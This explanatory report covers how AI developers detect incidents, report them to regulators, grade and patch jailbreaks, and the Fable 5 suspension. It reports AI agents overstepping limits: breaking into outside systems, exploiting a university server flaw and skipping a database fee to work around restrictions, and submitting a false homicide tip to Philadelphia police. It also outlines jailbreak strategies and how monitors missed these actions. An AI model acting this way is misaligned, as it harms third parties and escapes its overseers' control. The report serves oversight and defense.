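How useful the buttons are depends on how many flags arrive, what share of them point to a real fault, and how soon someone acts on them. The share that point to a real fault is likely to be low when failures are rare, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day and users flag 0.5 percent of ordinary answers because they are wrong, dull or unhelpful. A fault then appears, and users flag 5 percent of the faulty answers, ten times the usual rate.

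| Invented scenario | Faulty answers per day | Total flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 50,000 |
| Rare fault that users dislike | 1,000 | 50,045 |
| Common fault that users dislike | 100,000 | 54,500 |
| Common fault that users like (0.1 percent flagged) | 100,000 | 49,600 |

With the rare fault, only 50 of the 50,045 flags concern faulty answers, so staff would have to read about a thousand flags to find one. The rise of 45 would also be hidden in the daily total, which would vary by a couple of hundred by chance even if every user decided independently whether to flag. The common fault is easy to see if users dislike it, but if they like it, the number of flags falls slightly and a product team might think the model had improved.

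Developers can find failures more easily by sorting flags by topic or comparing a new version with the old one. For example, 50 flags that mention the same drug are much easier to spot when grouped than when scattered. But sorting works only when somebody has flagged the failure, so it misses harmful answers that users were satisfied with.

### Public outcry and complaints from victims

Public criticism can work faster than the feedback buttons because many people see the same evidence and journalists pick it up. It worked well for Grok, whose replies appear on a public social network. When users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore unfavorable sources about Musk and Trump, xAI had little choice but to respond. Usually only the user sees a private chatbot conversation, so a failure there becomes public only if that person recognizes it and posts it. People also tend to protest failures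 that look bad in a screenshot, which slightly worse advice rarely does, even when it reaches thousands of people.

When an AI agent causes harm, the victim may never have used the product. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents and went to the FBI, but it is a technology company that monitors its own systems closely. A city office or small business may not notice an intrusion, and if it does, it may not know that an AI model was responsible, let alone which developer to contact.

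### Automated review of logs

A developer's logs contain the conversations and actions that users, victims and journalists never report. The logs are far too large for people to read, so software has to select which records a person will see, either while the model is working or days to months later.

Reviewing requests later lets a company see them in context. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in 2025 that people can jailbreak any model, so the company does not rely on its models refusing every bad request. Classifiers pick out suspicious activity, and investigators use Claude to help read many prompts and answers together. According to Klein, this is how Anthropic discovered a Chinese hacking operation that was using its models. A single request to scan a system for weaknesses could come from a criminal or from someone protecting that system. The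 difference may become clear only after several more requests, when an attacker has already received several answers.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives rare figures from a large search of transcripts (full records of a model's work on a task). The company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. But the AI agent that Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. That set contained a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August.

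Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training exercises and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It proceeded in two stages:

1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for incidents.

The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. That is one known incident for every 2.3 million transcripts that reached the second stage. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 380 years of full-time work to do the second stage. Automated review is therefore the only practical option at this scale, but it requires the developer to trust one model's judgment of another model's behavior.

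The wider search rediscovered all four incidents, which is reassuring, but this is a small test. A search that catches 70 percent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, assuming each is equally hard to find. The four were also alike because they all came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a configuration error had given it some. The search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

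Anthropic found the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. The company might have found it anyway, but preparing records for an outsider gave staff a reason to check which records they had. A developer that reviews only its own selection of logs can easily repeat the same omission.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in Philadelphia shows how a developer can miss a harmful action even when it controls the test and has the full record. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations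 and internal use* (2026).

On July 18, at 11:27 p.m., the model filled in a tip form about an unsolved homicide on a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

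The police never investigated the tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it marked as spam in the website's records. Officials did not explain why, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The filter kept investigators from wasting time on the tip, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. If a detective had spent a day on the tip, someone might have traced it to Anthropic much sooner.

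Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on October 7, nine days later. Anthropic says it was October 8 and that it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

Nearly 90% of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting could have saved at most nine days. Those nine days are still hard to justify, because the company could have warned the police before it finished its review. An early warning could have mattered a lot if the tip had reached an investigator.

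### Why the developer's monitoring missed it

The tip was outside what Anthropic was monitoring for. The company's real-time classifier for agents looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Haiku was supposed to be on the web and used a public form in the normal way, so by that description the classifier would probably not have reacted even if it had been running in July. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent tests of unreleased models, but Haiku 4.5 had been released the previous October.

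A scan for break-ins can also miss harmful actions that don't involve one. On September 9, almost three weeks before it found the tip, Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. The two findings are consistent, because Anthropic reported only that there were no other incidents as serious as the four break-ins, and it regards the tip as much less serious. But a clean result is weak evidence about failures outside the search's definition. To find the tip, a reviewer had to ask whether the model should have submitted that particular form, which depended on what the form was for.

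The same investigation found other cases, some on the websites of US government agencies. Bot Mutiny describes a model that used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server after it could not reach a tool it needed, and another that queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, where the model works around a restriction when it can't complete its task. The police tip seems to have a different cause. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. A monitor that looks for signs of deceptive intent in a model's reasoning might therefore have found none, even though the message was false.

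Сизов (2026) says in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that these cases came to light in a review that began in July, and takes this as a sign that the company could not see its models' behavior well in real time. That seems fair for the types of action the review uncovered, but it would be too strong a conclusion about all of Anthropic's monitoring, since successful real-time blocks rarely make the news.

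Models in public use are harder to monitor in some ways because deployed agents do far more work, and companies that run open-weight models on their own computers may send the developer no logs. But monitoring is also easier in one way, because most deployed agents work for a person who may notice an odd result, whereas nobody was waiting for the output of Haiku's random webpage tasks. Users are still a weak safeguard if the task looks finished. A person who asks an agent to fill in ten forms may check that it did so without reading what it wrote in each one.

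After the incident, Anthropic built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. Passing these tests is a sensible minimum, but they cover only failures the company already knows about. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. In effect, it decided that detection was not yet good enough and chose prevention instead. It cannot easily do the same for customers, many of whom pay for agents because the agents can use the web.

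Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce, who formerly led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. The omission that was found during preparations for METR supports his argument. Outside reviewers would face the same enormous volume of logs, so they may contribute most by questioning which logs the developer searched and what it searched for.

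### Deadlines for telling a regulator

Anthropic told Philadelphia about the tip voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have each set a deadline for reporting more serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
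| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law's 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is best placed to act, such as the police. The office must also accept reports from the public, so people can report incidents without going through the company.

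Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act, including its 72-hour reporting deadline, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting incidents by type of harm. Developers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Harm to health includes mental health, so the Code could cover cases where a sycophantic model seriously harms a user. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents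 without undue delay.

These deadlines would have made little difference in the Philadelphia case. The tip injured nobody and fell far below California's threshold. Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day deadline would have run from September 28 to October 13. Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare, 81 days after the model sent the tip. New York's deadline would have required a report by about October 1, but it would not have shortened the 72 days it took to detect the tip.

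A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives developers some incentive to search their logs less thoroughly, because they will then discover fewer incidents to report. One remedy is to require monitoring as well. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, combines incident reporting with a commitment to monitor models after release and to give independent evaluators access to them. These commitments make deliberate neglect harder to defend, but they don't guarantee that anyone will find a particular failure within a given time.

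Jailbreaks mostly fall outside the California and EU reporting rules until someone is hurt. If a researcher shows that a universal jailbreak works on a model with millions of users, the discovery does not by itself trigger California's 15-day reporting deadline or any of the EU Code's incident deadlines. The developer may have to reassess its safeguards under other provisions, but regulators might not receive an incident report about the jailbreak until after an attacker has used it.

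### Deadlines for fixing the fault

None of the three sets of rules specifies how many days a developer has to repair the fault behind an incident. The EU Code comes closest to tracking a repair to completion. It requires the developer to update the authorities at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and to file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer could therefore take six months to resolve an incident and still file every report on time.

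Other obligations may still force the company to act. The Code commits developers to keeping risks at an acceptable level, and a regulator that receives monthly reports of the same unresolved fault can ask why the company hasn't fixed it. A lawsuit, or the threat of one, may make the company act sooner than either.

A reasonable objection to a fixed repair deadline is that one short enough to matter for a quick classifier update could push developers to rush a new kind of defense and declare a weak patch finished. A deadline for containment would avoid some of this problem, because a company can switch off a feature or restrict access long before it understands the fault. Regulators could also enforce it more easily, since checking whether a feature is still available is much simpler than checking whether a patch works.

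## How a reported jailbreak is graded and repaired

The reporting rules set no deadline for repairs, so developers decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is and how quickly to fix it. During triage, staff reproduce the jailbreak, judge what it adds to what an attacker could already do, and choose a response. Judging what the jailbreak adds causes the most argument. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one report, and Claude Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Anthropic published a draft severity scale soon after the model returned.

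### Reproducing the report

To reproduce a jailbreak, staff need the exact prompt, the model version and the product the researcher used, since a chat application and a programming interface may have different safeguards. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work. If a technique works one time in ten, staff must try it 29 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and 299 times if it works one time in a hundred.

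An answer that gets past the safeguards may still be wrong. Staff can run attack code on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but checking instructions for a biological weapon takes a specialist, who has to judge them without carrying them out. Staff also need to try the jailbreak on other harmful requests to find out whether it is narrow or universal.

Stored conversations can show whether anyone else has already used the technique. If attackers have, the repair becomes much more urgent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study and fix jailbreaks, although customers dislike this.

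### The draft severity scale

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. On July 3, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described the draft scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss risk. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

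Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets and tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
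| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain depends on hacking skill, while ease of weaponization depends on skill at using language models. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if its output helps people who are already expert hackers. If it produces ten possible attacks and only an expert could tell which one works, its capability gain falls, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

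The grading proceeds in three steps:

1. Graders score capability gain. If the score is zero, they stop, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is.
2. Otherwise, they score the other three axes and add up all four scores. The total gives a provisional level.
3. They may raise that level but may not lower it.

Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise a level. The model may have produced something so dangerous that the output alone calls for a response, the flaw may have no quick fix, or the jailbreak may be much worse when combined with others that are still open.

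Treating the provisional level as a floor is a sensible precaution, since developers have an incentive to understate severity. It prevents a company from lowering the level after adding up the scores. But the company can still choose low scores in the first place, and a zero for capability gain ends the process before the floor applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an outside expert, which would help. They would also require the company's leadership to sign off on any decision to overrule that expert, and would count those decisions in published statistics.

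### Grading Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a software flaw called Log4Shell. According to Beraud (2024), the flaw was in Log4j, a logging tool used by Java applications worldwide, and became known in December 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws.

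Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the capability gain is well above zero and grading continues. If the technique worked only on this one vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. The graders could then raise the level, because a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's examples of an output that justifies raising it.

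Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds the same flaw. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Grading stops there and the result is CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing as in the 2021 example.

CVSS rates the flaw in the software, so Log4Shell's score is still 10, while the CJS scale rates what the attacker gains from the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS and two later systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization uses a series of questions to help an organization make decisions such as whether to patch at once or wait. The CJS scale combines parts of all three, since it covers severity, the likelihood of use and, for the worst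 cases, the response.

### How a grade can change or mislead

A jailbreak's CJS level can become outdated even if the jailbreak itself doesn't change. The level may fall when a competitor releases a stronger model, because attackers then gain less from the jailbreak. It may rise overnight if someone posts the technique online. A developer that graded a report as low priority in March would therefore need to review it again in April.

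The rule on zero capability gain also depends heavily on which tools graders choose for comparison. If graders include models that anyone can jailbreak easily, the least protected model on the market lowers the grade of jailbreaks reported to every other developer. But if they leave such models out, a developer may spend weeks blocking answers that attackers can get elsewhere. The rule makes most sense when the other models give the same help without a jailbreak, which was the comparison Anthropic made for Fable 5.

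The discoverability score has a different weakness. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, even though someone else could still find it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by Gleave that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A secret jailbreak of that kind is probably not very hard to discover, so a score of zero would understate its risk.

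Other scales avoid some of these problems by measuring something simpler. The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from 0DIN, an AI security group, scores from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content a model produces in areas such as illegal drugs and chemical weapons, and these scores feed into a total from 0 to 10 (Thal, 2026). The results should be easier to reproduce because graders don't have to survey every other tool. But a model that repeats a recipe from a public website could score high while giving an attacker almost nothing new.

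FAR.AI, Gleave's organization, rates developers' safeguards rather than individual jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions, which estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. These estimates help compare companies but are little help in deciding which reported jailbreaks to fix first.

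In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* on November 10 that it resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The scales differ more in their backing, since the forum's members include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic did not name among its partners. With a common scale, a company that receives another member's jailbreak could tell more easily how soon to test it. But a grade shortens the exposure window only if the company also commits to fixing jailbreaks of that grade within a set time.

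### Choosing a response

Anthropic has committed to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These measures should shorten the wait before work begins, particularly for a report that arrives on a Friday night, but they don't set a deadline for the protections to reach all users.

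The example also describes an attack that is already under way. A developer that waited for evidence of such damage would respond too late to help the first victims, so the promise will be more useful if Anthropic also applies it to jailbreaks that could cause this kind of damage but haven't yet.

For less severe jailbreaks, the developer has to weigh the benefit of a quick block against the harmless requests it would stop. Waiting can be reasonable if the capability gain is zero. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic considered the gain negligible and made the repair anyway.

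### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

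Researchers at Amazon then found the technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write one piece of exploit code, and their report reached the government. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Department of Commerce that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

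Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1.

The new classifier lets the reported technique through in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and Anthropic expects that any information the model then gives will be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also produces more false positives in coding, and the model's filters already blocked many harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic did not publish a figure for the increase, so it is difficult to judge whether the repair was worth the extra false positives.

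When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user may get much the same help from it. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the technique was harmless, but it also means the repair probably did little to reduce what attackers could do.

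### The disagreement over severity

The government cited national security but gave little other public explanation. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT‑5.6 model to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were worried about the hacking abilities of the newest models in general, and that the Amazon report may have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

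The officials had plausible reasons for caution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Three days after the release, officials had evidence that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and they may have doubted that anyone yet knew how much further the technique could go. If it was the first part of a universal jailbreak, waiting for certainty could have been harmful.

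Anthropic bases its case on its tests of other models. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Under the draft scale, these results would probably put the Amazon technique at CJS-0.

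The tests are good evidence of what the report contained, but they can't rule out that the same technique would have worked on harder problems. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That judgment covers the safeguards as a whole, and Anthropic does not report what the center thought of the Amazon technique.

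Anthropic's descriptions of the technique also changed somewhat. On June 12, it wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30, it added that the model had once written exploit code. Anthropic's rules accompanying the draft scale list exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the original safeguards did fail at something they were meant to do. The failure may still have been harmless, since weaker models could write the same code. Both sides could therefore have been right, the government in worrying that a safeguard had failed and Anthropic in saying that attackers had gained nothing from it.

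Anthropic warned on June 12 that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. This seems correct if every advanced model has narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic believes. A shared scale might prevent a similar dispute, but only if governments trusted the developer's scores or could check them. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

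### Engineering time and dispute time

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Anthropic did not publish the date it finished the new classifier, so the time it spent on engineering can only be estimated.

| Period in June and July 2026 | Length | Known activity |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to June 12 | 3 days | Model in use; Amazon's report reaches the government; Anthropic compares the results with other models |
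| June 12 to June 30 | 18 days | Review of evidence, building and testing of the classifier, government testing, negotiation |
| June 30 to July 1 | 1 day | Return to Anthropic's own products |

Anthropic finished its first round of triage by the evening of the order. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the government's action and had checked that other models could do the same things. At that point it called the order a misunderstanding and did not mention a repair.

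If the Fable 5 classifier took the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic's 2025 weapons report allows for such an adjustment, 8 to 17 of the 18 days went to other activities. This estimate is rough because the report's timings were for a different subject and the government was closely involved in the new classifier. Some of the remaining time went to outside testing, which is neither engineering nor dispute and which a careful developer might want anyway.

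The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organizations four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Officials were evidently also deciding whom to trust with these models, and improving the classifier could not have settled that question.

Because of the suspension, the technique was usable on Fable 5 for about three days, instead of 22 if the model had stayed online until July 1. But by Anthropic's assessment, suspending the model for those 19 days prevented almost no harm, while hundreds of millions of people lost access to it.

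### Disclosure deadlines for software flaws

Software companies have had similar arguments with outside researchers for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes it once the company fixes it or a deadline passes. The deadline gives the company time to act and prevents it from ignoring the report forever.

Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other organizations' software and sets those organizations deadlines of this kind. On November 16, it announced much shorter deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

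| Event | Until the end of 2026 | Reports from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high-severity or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication of a flaw that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

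Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. Models can now help write fixes, so repairs should take less time. And when one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too, so the flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. The company reports that independent rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but doesn't say how common.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw once had a 10 percent chance of rediscovery within 90 days and that better models make rediscovery five times as frequent. The chance within 90 days rises to 41 percent. A 30-day deadline lowers it to 16 percent, and it would take an 18-day deadline to restore the original 10 percent. If the rate keeps rising, 30 days may soon be too long as well.

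Some flaws can't be fixed that quickly. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is difficult to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. Deadlines can also slip. When Anthropic announced the change, some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day limit without publication, and it gave the people responsible for the software another 30 days.

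### Applying those deadlines to jailbreaks

The argument from rediscovery applies well to jailbreaks. Many people try to jailbreak popular models, often with similar methods, and Gleave's results suggest that they don't need unusual skill. A developer takes a considerable risk if it spends three months on a report because only one researcher knows the technique. Several companies may also need to act on one report, as with a flaw in shared software such as Log4j, so a common deadline would keep the slowest from delaying the others.

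The comparison with software works less well after a fix. When a software company releases a patch, its customers usually have to install it, and publishing the flaw gives them a reason to hurry. A developer that hosts its own model can update the safeguards without any action from users. Publishing the details of a jailbreak therefore does less to protect users than publishing a software flaw, although it still lets other developers and outside experts check their own systems. Open-weight models are an exception, since people run their own copies and the developer can't make them install an update.

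Central control also weakens the case for long deadlines. Much of the time in a software deadline is for testing on many different systems and waiting for customers to update. A developer that can build a classifier in an afternoon needs less time. Thirty days might be a reasonable limit for a jailbreak that requires a new kind of defense, but it seems far too long for one that a routine classifier update can block.

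It is harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed than when a software bug has. A programmer can often correct the faulty code and show that the original attack no longer works for anyone. A classifier that blocks a jailbreak technique 99 percent of the time leaves the underlying ability in the model, and it may also block legitimate work. A deadline for fixing jailbreaks would therefore have to specify how often the developer must block the technique and how many more harmless requests it may block as a result. Otherwise, a company could meet the deadline with a filter that barely works, or with one that makes the model useless to programmers.

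A disclosure deadline also limits how long a flaw stays secret, not how long people can exploit it. If Fable 5 had stayed online from June 12 to June 30, the Amazon technique could have worked for all 18 days, and Anthropic would still have met a 30-day deadline.

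## What a patch blocks and what gets past it

A common way to patch a jailbreak is to retrain a safeguard classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. In published tests, these patches stop nearly all repetitions of a known attack and most variants of it. But over several months, the few variants that still work can produce more harmful outputs than the original jailbreak did before the patch.

### Why a classifier is quicker to update than a model

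Retraining a chatbot's main model can change any of its abilities, including writing, reasoning and programming. A classifier only has to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful, so developers can use a much smaller model for it and test an update by measuring which attacks it blocks and how many harmless requests it stops. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. By contrast, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* a classifier at the Chinese security company Sangfor that takes about six hours to train on eight processors.

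Some classifiers need no retraining because they read a written policy along with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool of this kind, and staff can change its policy faster than they could retrain a classifier. The drawback is heavy use of computing power, with safety reasoning taking up as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total in some launches. OpenAI also found that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than the public version of the tool.

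### How rapid response works

The rapid-response method of Peng and colleagues turns a known jailbreak into a patch in four steps:

1. The developer observes a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognize harmful answers afterward, but not quickly enough to stop them.
2. A language model summarizes the attack's strategy and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. In the main experiment it made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
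3. The developer trains the classifier that screens incoming requests on the original attacks and their imitations, together with an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer resets the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, so that the system refuses the same share of harmless requests as before.

Much of the effect comes from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the observed attacks alone, about 12 percent of test attacks, including both repeats and variants, still succeeded. With the full set of imitations, that fell to about 1.3 percent, even though many of the imitations were poor. In one, a request about a bomb had turned into a request about an emergency warning device.

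### The original experiment

Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreaking strategies on GPT‑4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, all protected by the same classifier. Some strategies hid a harmful request in code or inside another task, some led up to it over several messages, and others gave the model many examples of bad behavior or told it to change its rules. They also prepared a variant of each strategy, for instance by adding another disguise or switching to a different code.

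They compared five ways of using the imitations:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the existing classifier on the imitations | Best on repeated attacks and on variants |
| Text patterns | Blocks prompts that match patterns written by a language model | Strong on repeated attacks, much weaker on variants |
| Similarity classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on variants |
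| Examples for the classifier | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks before it judges a request | Lost less of its effect on variants |
| Added reminder | Adds text to the user's prompt that reminds the model of its principles | Sometimes better on variants than on repeated attacks |

Retraining the classifier after one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6 percent on the same attacks and 93.6 percent on variants. These reductions are relative to the earlier rate, so if 60 in 100 attempts with a variant had worked before the patch, about 4 in 100 would still work.

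The result for variants is impressive for a single example, but it probably overestimates how well a real patch would work. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody in the experiment looked for weaknesses in the new classifier.

### The case for responding quickly

Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response because attempts to build a permanent defense have a poor record. People have publicly broken many proposed language-model defenses within hours of their release. A decade of research and thousands of papers on similar attacks against image-recognition systems have also brought limited progress. If every defense eventually fails, a developer may gain more from making repairs fast and easy than from another attempt at a perfect defense.

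This argument works only if the developer spots jailbreaks early and has clear procedures and largely automatic systems for building, testing and releasing updates. The harm must also take more than one or two answers to cause. It helps if attackers try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model swear, before they use it for anything dangerous, because the developer then has a chance to notice it. A developer can improve its own procedures but has little control over how attackers behave, and Peng and colleagues call for more research into how people actually misuse models.

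### Later tests and a live deployment

The 2024 experiment used models that are now old and attacks that researchers had generated with software. Anthropic tested the idea again in 2025 with about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its earlier classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, trained on imitations of the earlier half and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

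Anthropic's test is more realistic in one respect, because people had written the attacks over time and the classifier had to handle later ones. But those people were attacking the old classifiers and had no chance to respond to the new one. Anthropic expected some future attacks to get around such updates entirely and require a different kind of protection.

Ming and colleagues provide evidence from a product in daily use. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its classifier with a largely automatic system that looks for familiar harmful requests disguised in new ways and for harmful topics the classifier never learned. Staff confirm each new threat. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system trains and tests a new version of the classifier.

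An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The company's older manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data, and staff took over after the system failed twice.

These times don't include the period before anyone noticed the threat. The system's automatic search for new harmful topics alerts staff only after it finds at least 30 similar conversations, so the exposure window could be much longer than a day. The system also handles only single exchanges, but some jailbreaks work gradually over a long conversation.

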